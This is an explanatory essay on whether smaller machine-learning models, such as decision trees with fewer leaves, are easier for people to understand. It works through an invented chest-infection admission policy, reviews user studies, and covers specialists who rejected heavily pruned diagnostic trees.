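# Is a smaller model easier for people to understand? Model size as a measure of comprehensibility

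## What model size and comprehensibility mean, and how each is measured

In machine learning, model size is the number of parts in a predictive model, such as the leaves of a decision tree or the rules in a rule set. Comprehensibility is how well a given person can understand a model and use it for a given task. Many researchers who build models for people to read treat small size as a sign of comprehensibility, and they choose between models by counting their parts.

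A program can count a tree's leaves instantly, whereas testing whether a nurse understands the tree requires a nurse to take part, a set of questions and often approval from an ethics board. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives these requirements as the reason researchers use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs. That was too many for people to evaluate, so the study counted nodes in trees and non-zero coefficients in linear models. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) likewise treats the number of leaves as the main thing that makes a tree interpretable. *Literati* (2026), another paper on learning trees,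 gives the usual reason, which is that a person has a realistic chance of reproducing a smaller model's predictions by hand.

If model size is a poor proxy for comprehensibility, algorithms that minimize it could do harm. Shrinking a decision tree can make it less accurate or remove information that a doctor wanted, without making it any easier to understand.

### One admission policy in five forms

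Take an invented clinic with records of 100 patients who came in with chest infections. Doctors admitted 30 of them to hospital and sent 70 home. The records hold three features for each patient: age, breathing rate and oxygen saturation (how much of the oxygen that the blood could carry it is carrying). From these records an algorithm learns a decision tree:

- Is oxygen saturation below 92%?
  - Yes: **admit**.
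  - No: is the patient 65 or older?
    - No: **send home**.
    - Yes: does the patient take 30 or more breaths a minute?
      - Yes: **admit**.
      - No: **send home**.

A doctor starts at the top and follows the answers down to a leaf, which holds the prediction. This tree has seven nodes, of which four are leaves and three are internal nodes, which each hold a question. Its depth, the number of questions on the longest path, is three. Each path from the top to a leaf is equivalent to an IF-THEN rule, so there are as many rules as leaves, as Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*. Written out in full, the four rules contain one, two, three and three conditions, for a total of nine.

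Only some of these counts are interchangeable. When every question has two answers, a tree has one fewer internal node than it has leaves, so counting either gives the same ranking. Depth can differ between trees with the same number of leaves. A tree with eight leaves is three questions deep if it branches evenly, and seven deep if every question splits off a single leaf.

The clinic could also write the same policy as a rule set, which is an unordered collection of rules: IF oxygen is below 92% THEN admit; IF the patient is 65 or older AND takes 30 or more breaths a minute THEN admit; in all other cases, send home. A patient may satisfy both rules, which is harmless here because both lead to admission. When overlapping rules give different outcomes, the model needs a way to choose between them, such as a vote.

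In a rule list, the order of the rules matters. Suppose a doctor first tries "IF oxygen is below 92% THEN admit", then "ELSE IF the patient is under 65 THEN send home", then "ELSE IF the patient takes 30 or more breaths a minute THEN admit", and sends everybody else home. The third rule states only one condition, but the doctor reaches it only after the first two rules have failed to apply. The full reason for that admission therefore has three parts: the patient's oxygen is at least 92%, the patient is at least 65, and the patient takes 30 or more breaths a minute.

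A decision table has a column for each feature and a row for each combination of feature values. A table with three yes-or-no features has eight rows, and merging the rows where a feature's value makes no difference can reduce that to four.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a patient could get two points for low oxygen, one for being 65 or older and one for fast breathing, and be admitted with a total of two or more. This rule gives the same decision as the tree for every possible patient.

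| Form | Size of the clinic's policy |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 4 leaves, 3 internal nodes, depth 3 |
| Rule set | 2 rules and a default, 3 conditions |
| Rule list | 3 rules and a default, 3 written conditions |
| Decision table | 8 rows, or 4 after merging |
| Linear model | 3 non-zero weights and a threshold |

All five models use three features and make identical predictions. The other numbers differ because they are counts of different things. A doctor with one patient reads only part of most of these models, so the number of conditions behind a single prediction (the explanation size) can be much smaller than any count of the whole model.

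### Learning and pruning a tree

The standard algorithms build a tree greedily, one question at a time. They start with all 100 records in one group, try every question the features allow, and keep the one that leaves the groups least mixed. Entropy is a common measure of how mixed a group is. If p is the share of patients in a group who were admitted, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 0 when all patients had the same outcome and 1 when half were admitted.

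For the whole clinic, p is 0.3 and the entropy is 0.88. Suppose doctors admitted 18 of the 20 patients with oxygen below 92% (entropy 0.47) and 12 of the other 80 (entropy 0.61). The average, weighted by group size, is 0.58. If no other question gives a lower average, the algorithm puts the oxygen question at the top of the tree. It then repeats the search inside each group, and stops when a group has only one outcome or too few patients to divide.

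This procedure tends to go on too long. Suppose that doctors admitted only two of the clinic's patients who were under 65 and had normal oxygen, and that these two happened to be the only teenagers in that group. One more question, "under 20?", sorts the group perfectly. It adds a fifth leaf but no new feature, since the tree already uses age, and it will probably be wrong about the next teenager who comes in. Pruning means cutting such branches from a learned tree. One way is to set some records aside while the tree grows, then remove any branch that doesn't improve predictions for those patients.

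Pruning of this kind aims to improve accuracy on new cases, and a more readable tree is a by-product. Readability was also an early motive for pruning. In *Simplifying Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) complained that accurate trees were often too complex for experts to understand, and doubted whether such trees should be called knowledge.

Some newer algorithms, including several that *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* reviews, search for the best tree as a whole. They favour small trees by minimising the share of errors plus a fixed penalty for every leaf. Suppose the five-leaf tree gets 3 of the clinic's 100 records wrong and the four-leaf tree gets 5 wrong. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the larger tree scores better, at 0.08 against 0.09. With a penalty of 0.03, the smaller tree scores better, at 0.17 against 0.18. Accuracy on new patients justifies some penalty, but anyone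 who sets it higher than accuracy requires is assuming that readers benefit from the smaller tree.

### Testing whether people understand a model

Most definitions of comprehensibility are based on how many mistakes people make when using a model. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) defines one model as more comprehensible than another, with respect to a task, if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) describes a stricter definition, which the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton and colleagues proposed in 2018. They defined a program's comprehensibility for a human population as the average accuracy with which its members classify new material after they have studied the program briefly and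 can no longer see it. A doctor who can look at a decision tree only has to follow it, but under Muggleton's definition the doctor also has to remember it, so size would probably matter more.

Under both definitions, the score depends on the reader as well as the model, so a physician and a lay user can get different scores from the same tree. Neither definition covers whether the reader believes the model. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The model is easy to apply but conflicts with common knowledge about weather. They therefore distinguish comprehensibility from justifiability (agreement with what the user already knows) and from plausibility (how willing a user is to accept the model as an explanation).

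For the tests themselves, the usual reference is a survey design by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (2014), with six tasks. Bibal, Dumas and Frénay (2019), in *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning*, found that the six cover most of the experiments with users in this field. Applied to the clinic's tree, they look like this:

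| Task | What the person has to answer |
|---|---|
| Classify | A patient of 70 has 95% oxygen saturation and takes 32 breaths a minute. What does the tree predict? |
| Explain | What would have to change for the tree to send this patient home? |
| Validate | True or false: the tree admits every patient whose oxygen is below 92%. |
| Discover | Most patients whom the tree admits have low oxygen. What is unusual about the others? |
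| Rate | How easy is this tree to comprehend, on a scale of five steps? |
| Compare | Which of these two trees is easier to comprehend? |

"Classify" is the simulation task, in which a person works out by hand what the model predicts. "Explain", despite its name, is a what-if question. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) has a what-if test in the other direction, in which the person is told of a small change to the input and has to work out what happens to the prediction. To explain a prediction in the ordinary sense, people have to give the reasons in their own words. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) lists such free-text questions as a separate type and warns that multiple choice can overstate understanding, since people may guess or recognise a right answer they could not have produced. The clinic's tree has only two possible predictions,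 so random guessing would get about half the "classify" questions right.

Another test is whether people can find a model's errors, which is arguably the test closest to what a hospital needs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) examined whether people notice when a model makes a sizable mistake and correct for it. In the clinic, a 40-year-old man arrives with normal oxygen, but he is confused and barely responsive. The tree's answer is to send him home, because it contains no question about confusion. A doctor could apply the tree correctly to every patient and still not notice this mistake.

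These tests record two kinds of data. Classifying, answering what-if questions, validating, discovering and finding errors all have right answers, so an experimenter can measure performance by the share of correct answers and the time people took. Rating and comparing record opinions about how easy a tree is to understand, which have no right answer, so they measure perceived understandability. Careful experimenters collect both kinds and report them separately. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), for example, reports people's predictions of an AI system's decisions separately from their answers to a short satisfaction questionnaire. Piltaver and colleagues put the rating and comparing tasks last, so that people would judge the trees after working with them.

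Subject matter can also distort the result. Piltaver and colleagues picked trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and fish, so that no participant would have an advantage. But a participant who recognises the animal may answer without reading the tree.

### What size must do to count as a valid proxy

A useful size measure should at least rank models in roughly the same order as people's comprehension does. If readers make more mistakes with a 12-leaf tree than with a 4-leaf tree, and still more with a 40-leaf tree, then leaf count meets this requirement for those trees and that task. Doshi-Velez and Kim held that evaluation without people is most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy. A literature survey by Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, found very little such validation. Researchers who relied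 on heuristics such as size did not test them with users, and researchers who surveyed users did not try to derive better heuristics from the answers.

The order also has to hold across different readers and types of model. Students may find a tree of four leaves easier than one of ten, while cardiologists see no difference or reject the smaller one as too simple for the disease, an objection the computer scientist Alex Freitas has pressed. Different types of model are also measured in different units. The clinic's policy can be expressed as four leaves, two rules or three weights, but those numbers don't show which form a nurse would handle best. Bibal and Frénay make the same point about the nodes of a tree and the nodes of a neural network. Billa and colleagues use size only to compare models within one family.

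When an algorithm minimises a tree's leaf count to make the tree easier to understand, it uses the count as a surrogate for comprehensibility. Medical trials often use surrogates too, such as measuring blood pressure in place of deaths. According to the reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a surrogate must do more than correlate with the outcome in patients, because a treatment's effect on the surrogate must also track its effect on the outcome. Pruning a tree is like giving the treatment. Even if people generally understand small trees better than large ones, cutting a particular tree from ten leaves to four does not necessarily make it easier to understand. Small trees may come from simple problems, and the simplicity of the problem may be what helps the reader.

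This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes checking whether the measure and the goal stay correlated during optimisation, and then what happens to the goal itself. For trees, that would mean testing readers on the trees an algorithm produces as the penalty per leaf increases.

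A proxy such as model size is most likely to fail at extreme values. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways a proxy can fail, which includes the case where its relation to the goal changes at those values. If the clinic's penalty is raised to 0.20 per leaf, a single leaf that sends everybody home beats the four-leaf tree (0.50 against 0.85, where lower is better), although it is wrong about 30 patients in 100.

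So a proxy can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Leaf count might rank trees correctly for students but not for physicians, or for trees with 5 to 50 leaves but not for smaller ones. Whether it is a good proxy also depends on the task. If comprehension means applying the model without mistakes, minimising size has worked as intended, because nobody can misapply the single-leaf tree. But that tree gives a doctor almost no help in learning about chest infections or noticing which patients the model gets wrong.

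## The case that smaller models are easier to understand

A doctor who uses the clinic's four-leaf tree answers at most three questions per patient. If the tree had 1,000 leaves, some patients would need at least ten questions, and a doctor who wanted to know which patients the tree admits in general would have to read 1,000 paths. Defenders of small models think this extra work makes a model harder to understand. People can keep only a few items in mind at once. Each added step takes time and creates another chance of error, and people can't check a model that is too long to read.

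A longer path through a decision tree gives a person more chances to slip. Suppose a tired doctor answers each question correctly 98% of the time, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of making no mistakes is 94% over three questions (0.98³), 82% over ten and 55% over thirty. Checking every answer twice would reduce the mistakes but take longer.

A smaller model can be easier to check for mistakes. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) recalls a well-known case in which a model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to pick out low-risk patients could have withheld the treatment that was keeping these people alive. The developers found the problem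 by reading the model. If the entry for asthma had been one of 5,000, they might never have reached it.

Hardly anyone disputes that a tiny model is easier to understand than a huge one. In a longer report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage and colleagues write that it is hard to imagine anyone finding a 5,000-node tree as interpretable as a 5-node one. But people who design models for human readers rarely face that choice. They have to choose between, say, a tree with 6 leaves and one with 15, and the claim that the smaller tree is easier to understand then needs evidence.

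### The limit of seven items

The argument from memory usually starts with the psychologist George Miller's 1956 article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Miller discussed two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a tone and had to say which tone of a known set it was. They were almost perfect with a few tones but began to confuse them when the set grew beyond about six. In the other, people heard a list of digits or words and immediately repeated it, and most managed about seven items. Miller suspected that the two limits were similar only by coincidence.

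For lists, the limit applies to chunks, meaning units that a person already knows. In an example from Lage and colleagues, the letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to somebody who reads them one by one, but three to somebody who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four chunks when people cannot rehearse or group the items.

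The list experiments don't show that a decision tree should have at most seven leaves, or four, because people in those experiments have to repeat the list from memory, whereas a decision tree stays on the page. A doctor following the clinic's tree for one patient only has to remember which question comes next, however many leaves the tree has.

Memory matters more when a reader has to combine several parts of a model. A reader has to keep a running total to add up a long linear model without a pencil, and has to remember which patients the earlier rules covered to work out whom a rule list admits in general. Limited memory also matters when the reader can't see the model, as under Muggleton's definition of comprehensibility, or when a health worker has to use it from memory.

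In a pilot of an experiment on apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate each apartment's price before seeing a model's prediction. On earlier apartments, some participants had seen a model with only two weights: $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Their estimates were closer to the predictions they had not yet seen than other participants' estimates were. The researchers suspect that these people had absorbed the two weights and were applying them. This would be an advantage of small models even when people don't have the model in front of them.

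### Counting the steps

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Dylan Slack and colleagues tested whether the number of steps in a prediction indicates how well people can work it out by hand. They recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that turns its total into a probability) and a neural network with only a few nodes. Participants worked out each model's prediction for one case, then took the what-if test, in which one input changed slightly. The data were artificial and the inputs had names such as "a" and "b", so nobody could answer from general knowledge. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that set out the arithmetic for the original case.

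The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Half of the right answers were "yes" and half were "no", so guessing would be right about 50% of the time on either question.

| Model | Original case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

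With the neural network, people's answers about the changed case were not distinguishable from guesses.

As a proxy, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to make one prediction. Each question in a tree takes three operations, because the computer fetches a value, compares it with a threshold, and checks whether it has reached a leaf. In the paper's example, a case that ends at a depth of 5 takes 17 operations, and one that ends at a depth of 10 takes 32. By the same arithmetic, the clinic's tree takes 5 operations for a patient with low oxygen and 11 for a 70-year-old with normal oxygen. So the count, like explanation size, can differ between two patients with the same tree.

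People took longer to answer as the number of operations rose. Slack and colleagues found the same pattern for the question about the changed case, most clearly with trees, although participants answered it much faster than the first question and so were probably not redoing the whole calculation. With decision trees, accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, which agrees with an earlier experiment by Huysmans and colleagues (2011) on tables, trees and rules. There was no clear trend in accuracy with logistic regression or neural networks. In their abstract, Slack and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy without limiting it to decision trees.

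Slack and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the missing trend. The regressions and networks covered a narrower range of operation counts than the trees did, and some participants may not have understood the arithmetic at all. Either could be right. But the table above also can't separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the model type, because every network required more operations than any regression. Comparing trees with the other models is also a problem, because following an arrow on a diagram is a different task from multiplying –85 by –0.21. The result for trees is therefore the best evidence in this study for the small-model position, since it compares trees only with other trees.

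The study also shows how quickly hand calculation becomes impractical. Some people spent more than half an hour on a neural network. The researchers dropped a planned dataset with ten inputs because pilot participants took too long, so the largest dataset they used had five. They think people may struggle with any model that needs more than about 100 operations. But only their neural networks reached that range, so this limit is a guess for other models.

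### Which kinds of size slow people down

"Size" can mean several things even within one type of model, and Lage and colleagues tried to find out which of them matter. They ran six experiments on rule sets, which they call decision sets, with 150 online participants in each. Participants read that a machine-learning system had worked out which foods aliens like, or which medicines help them. The researchers used aliens so that nobody would have relevant experience. The screen showed a few observations about an alien, the rules, and a glossary that listed, for example, which drugs are antibiotics.

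Each participant did three tasks. They picked a food or drug that fitted the rules (simulation), checked whether a given recommendation fitted them, and, in the hardest task, decided whether the answer would be different if one observation changed.

The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one property at a time. In two of the experiments, the rule set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the outcome of each rule had 2 or 5 terms. Two others varied the number of intermediate concepts between 1 and 5. In the clinic, an intermediate concept could be "frail", defined as being 65 or older and taking 30 or more breaths a minute. The rules can use the name or spell out the definition every time. The last two experiments varied how often the observations about the alien appeared in the rules.

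The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to reach a correct answer, in seconds.

| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each outcome | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | –13.0 | –7.9 |
| Observations repeated once more | +1.9 | +0.9 |

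Going from 2 lines to 10 therefore added eight or nine seconds, and going from one concept to five added about 24. The effect of repetition could easily be due to chance, and so could the effect of length in one of the two settings, once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests they ran. (According to their text, that setting was medicines, but the p-values in their tables point to recipes.) Participants also rated longer rule sets as harder to use, by 0.05 points per line on a five-point scale, or 0.4 points between the shortest and the longest.

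None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. People with ten lines got about as many answers right as people with two, and accuracy showed no sign of dropping once the rules went past seven lines. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the view that larger models cause mistakes.

Lage and colleagues think participants took longer with longer rule sets but still answered correctly because they had been told to put accuracy before speed. When pilot participants had a time limit, accuracy was much lower. The researchers expect that with limited time, longer rule sets would make people less accurate instead of slower. That would probably be a particular problem for medical staff, who rarely have unlimited time, but the main experiments did not test the effect of a time limit.

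The choice of participants is another reason for caution. The researchers kept only the 367 of 900 people who answered a full set of practice questions correctly. People who find a short rule set confusing would presumably do even worse with a long one, and the analysis left out most of them. But the models are intended for professionals with some training, who may resemble the 367 more than the rest.

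The researchers expected naming intermediate concepts to help, as chunks do in Miller's account, but people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name. This may be because "CIA" is a chunk only to people who already know it, whereas a participant who meets an invented name has to look up the definition. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether the disadvantage disappears once a concept is familiar, as "hypertension" is to a cardiologist.

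*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports an earlier, similar study. There, too, people were slower and less satisfied with longer explanations, and their accuracy tended to fall as length increased, though this effect was much weaker. Each repetition slowed people down by a little over two seconds in that study, so the absence of this effect from the later results may not mean much. The finding that longer explanations slow people down is more dependable, because it appeared in both studies.

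Even if smaller models are easier to understand, a designer still has to choose which measure of size to reduce. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage describes a method that uses people's performance with candidate models to guide the learning process. The results tended to favour different proxies for interpretability on different datasets. According to Slack and colleagues, the models were decision trees and the proxies included the number of nodes and the average path length.

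### From following a model to making good decisions

A person may be able to reproduce a model's predictions and still use them poorly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured both abilities in four experiments, in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Most also saw the predictions of a linear model, which used either all eight features or only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some of them could also see the model's weights.

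The researchers built the two models and picked the apartments so that, with one exception, both models displayed the same price for every apartment. Any difference in what people did must therefore come from how many features the model used and whether its weights were visible.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who guessed each prediction before seeing it. People who could see the two-feature model were clearly the most accurate. People who could see the eight-feature model were the least accurate, worse even than people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same results. These findings are probably the strongest experimental support for small models.

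The benefits did not extend to decisions. After seeing the model's prediction, participants gave their own estimate of the price. On average, they would have done better to copy the model. But people with the visible two-feature model stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model did, even though in the first experiment they said they had more confidence in their model. A third experiment, with 1,000 people, also found no difference between the two groups in how far participants moved from their own first estimate towards the model's.

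One result suggests that model size affects decisions too. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights made larger errors in their own price estimates than the other groups with a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, which makes it weaker evidence, but the result was the same in both experiments. It suggests that designers who want to show people a model's internals would be safer showing a small model.

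The results for error detection are harder to reconcile with the case for small models. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicts a price of 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 – $260,000, or $1,516,000. That is far too high, because a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

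The number of features had no consistent effect here. The difference was not significant in the first experiment, borderline in the second and clearer in the third, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues judged that there was no strong effect. Their fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model. Even with a model that small, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct its mistakes.

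The researchers suggest that the numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and that being able to simulate the model may also have made people's own estimates worse. People who saw the two weights could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million, and they had that figure in mind when they chose their own price. People who couldn't see the weights wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower figure and ended up closer to a sensible price.

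Two later results fit this account. In the third experiment, participants committed to a price before seeing any model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, some participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and for them seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves provide a good argument for small models. They knew which apartment to invent because they had read the model and seen from its large weight on bathrooms that it would misprice a small apartment with many of them. They note that this would have been harder to find if the weights had been hidden. Like the developers of the pneumonia model, they set out to examine the model, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another and had no particular reason to look for faults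 in it. So the claim that small models are easier to check is better supported for an auditor reading the model than for a doctor using it on a busy ward.

All of these participants were lay users working with small models. The longest rule set had ten lines and the largest linear model had eight weights. Differences between a tree of 10 leaves and one of 200 could well be greater. A professional's knowledge might also change the results in either direction.

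### 41 rules and 29,050 rules

Psychology may not give a maximum size for an understandable model, and Freitas argued in a 2014 position paper that practical experience doesn't either. Freitas cited one case in which 41 rules overwhelmed the people who had to read them, and another in which a user worked through 29,050 rules.

The first example comes from *Discovering Communicable Scientific Knowledge from Spatio-Temporal Data*, in which Schwabacher and Langley helped a team of Earth scientists predict plant cover from climate data. The scientists already had a published model of two linear equations, one for warmer places and one for cooler ones. A program called Cubist replaced it with 41 rules and raised the correlation between predicted and actual values from 0.86 to 0.91. The team liked the improvement but struggled to interpret the rules, and Schwabacher and Langley describe the number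 of rules as "simply overwhelming".

Some of the 41 rules also clearly made no sense, probably because the program had fitted chance patterns in the data. Each rule contained its own linear equation. The paper prints a two-rule version in full, and its equations have four and five terms. At that length, 41 equations would contain well over a hundred weights, so the model was very large compared with the clinic's rule set.

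Schwabacher and Langley responded by making every rule cover a larger share of the data, which produced shorter versions with one to 12 rules. They also drew a world map showing where each of six rules applied. The scientists found the map very interesting because they could recognise climate zones and mountain ranges in it. Schwabacher and Langley say they believe that models with fewer rules are generally easier to understand, but they do not report testing the scientists on the shorter versions. The map may have helped the scientists as much as reducing the number of rules did.

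Whether a person can get through 29,050 rules depends on what they want from them. A person can read the rules one at a time, keep the few that look interesting and forget the rest. This takes patience, but it never requires keeping more than one rule in mind. The Earth scientists, however, wanted an account of plant growth that they could explain to colleagues, so they needed the rules to make sense together.

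Freitas's two cases are a good argument against a fixed limit, such as seven rules or 40, but a weaker one against using size to rank models. The cases involved different readers, rules and purposes, and in neither did the same person compare a small model with a large one. A defender of small models can accept that some people cope with thousands of rules and still argue that each of them would have found half as many easier.

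### Size as a measure in current research

Researchers who build decision trees still rely on this reasoning, as *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) and *Literati* (2026) show. Researchers also apply the measure to neural networks far too large to work through by hand. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. In an ordinary transformer, almost every unit connects to many others, which makes it hard to tell what any one unit does. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights were zero, so each unit had only a few connections.

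They then looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. The tasks were simple ones in the programming language Python, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level, then counted the remaining connections. They took a smaller count to mean a more interpretable network. On this measure, the sparse networks had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability.

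Gao and colleagues also use pruning, but they judge interpretability by the size of a circuit, the part of the network that a person would read to understand one task. The smaller the circuit, the more interpretable the network. They found that larger sparse networks gave a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, so by their measure a network can become more interpretable as it grows.

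The researchers worked out by hand how several of the circuits function, which is evidence that people can understand them. But they did not test how well other people understood circuits of different sizes. The studies by Slack, Lage and their colleagues give some reason to expect that circuits with fewer connections would be quicker to trace. In those studies, though, each step was something the participants could read, such as a comparison between two numbers or the name of a symptom. To follow a circuit, a reader first has to find out what each unit responds to, and a count of connections does not measure that work.

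## Doctors who found small decision trees uninformative

In the experiments on small models, lay users answered questions about imaginary aliens, inputs called "a" and "b", and apartments they were not going to buy. Specialists may want something different from a model of their own field. In the 1980s and 1990s, computer scientists in Ljubljana showed learned decision trees to doctors, and at least two complained that the trees contained too little information.

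Freitas used evidence of this kind in the 2014 position paper to argue against treating size as the only measure of comprehensibility. One reason is that size doesn't reflect a model's content. Suppose somebody replaces the first question in the clinic's tree, about oxygen saturation, with "Is the patient's record number even?" The tree still has four leaves and a depth of three, so its size is the same by every measure, but no doctor could make sense of it. Freitas also argued that people won't accept an extremely simple model, and that some users preferred larger models.

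### A tree that asks only about fever

Freitas's example of extreme simplicity, a medical tree that tests only whether the patient has a fever, comes from Elomaa (1994). Elomaa was responding to the computer scientist Robert Holte in a dispute about how complicated a tree needs to be. Holte had reported in 1993 that, on the datasets researchers used most, very simple rules that each used one feature were almost as accurate as decision trees built by C4.5, a popular learning program. Elomaa replied in *In Defense of C4.5* that the difference in accuracy was small but still significant, and pointed out other weaknesses of very simple models.

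An algorithm that penalizes tree size heavily enough will produce something similar. In the clinic's records, a tree that uses only oxygen gets 14 of the 100 patients wrong: the 2 whom doctors sent home despite low oxygen, and the 12 whom they admitted despite normal oxygen. The four-leaf tree gets 5 wrong. But if each leaf adds 0.05 to the error rate, the oxygen-only tree has the lower, and therefore better, score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the four-leaf tree.

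Most doctors would presumably refuse to use the fever tree, but they would understand it. They can see at once that it would miss a seriously ill patient with a normal temperature. A defender of small models could even cite the example as support, since the fault is easy to see because the tree is so easy to understand. Freitas is right that people want more from a model than the ability to follow it. It is harder to say whether the other things they want should count as "comprehensibility", and the same question arises with the trees that real doctors rejected.

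### The specialist who put the branches back

The main medical case concerns the early diagnosis of rheumatic diseases. The records held 16 features from each patient's history, such as age, type of joint pain and how long morning stiffness lasted. There were eight possible diagnoses, including degenerative joint disease, inflammatory disease of the spine, and no rheumatic disease. ASSISTANT, a program researchers had developed with medical records in mind, learned decision trees from these data and pruned them.

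Lavrač (1991), in *Uporaba predznanja v induktivnem učenju* ("The use of background knowledge in inductive learning"), wrote that pruning in ASSISTANT made trees smaller, easier to understand and more accurate. Lavrač (1999), in *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine*, described a specialist who disagreed that pruning made trees easier to understand.

The researchers asked the specialist to judge how interpretable the rheumatology trees were. The specialist found many of them "unnatural", although they diagnosed patients significantly more accurately than medical experts did in the same domain. One comment was that "the trees didn't tell enough, they should give more information". The researchers explained that the program had cut branches on purpose, because the data were noisy and the shorter trees made better predictions. They then encouraged the specialist to put some of the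 cut branches back. The enlarged trees were less accurate, but the specialist still preferred them.

Lavrač took this account from an earlier text, probably Bratko's chapter *Machine Learning: Between Accuracy and Interpretability* (1997). The original study appears to be *Medical Analysis of Automatically Induced Diagnostic Rules* (Bratko, Janc and colleagues, 1989), in which a specialist assessed diagnostic rules for rheumatology. The specialist typically found that the rules described patients poorly because they included too few features.

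The nature of rheumatic diseases may be one reason for this reaction. *A prospective evaluation of the medical consultation system CADIAG-II/RHEUMA*, a study of a different diagnostic program in an Austrian outpatient clinic, notes that a rheumatic disease rarely has one feature that settles the diagnosis, so doctors usually rely on combinations of nonspecific findings. A specialist used to weighing ten weak signs together will find it strange when a tree reaches a diagnosis after two or three.

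Pruning also removes findings for reasons that have little to do with medicine. Suppose a branch rests on four patients, three of whom had gout. Four patients are too few to distinguish a real pattern from chance, so the program cuts the branch. A rheumatologist who has seen several hundred cases of gout may recognise the pattern and wonder why it is missing. Pruning may also remove a very important finding because it overlaps with a question higher up the tree. In the clinic's tree, a patient with low oxygen goes straight to "admit", and nothing on that path mentions breathing rate. A doctor can't tell from the tree whether breathing rate is irrelevant for this patient, adds nothing once oxygen is known, or was left out because there were too few records.

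The specialist may also have wanted to learn something from the trees rather than use them for prediction. According to Bratko, users in difficult domains often have hardly any interest in a model's predictions and use machine learning to explore their subject and get new ideas about it. A rheumatologist can already diagnose patients, and would learn very little from a tree made up of the three most obvious questions, however easy it is to apply.

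### Short rules had the same problem

Lavrač reports a similar reaction to CN2, a program that learns IF-THEN rules. CN2 starts with a rule that has no conditions, and so covers every patient, then adds conditions one at a time. Each new condition can only reduce the number of patients covered. With enough conditions, a rule will cover a single patient and be 100% accurate on the records, but this is very weak evidence that it will be right about the next patient.

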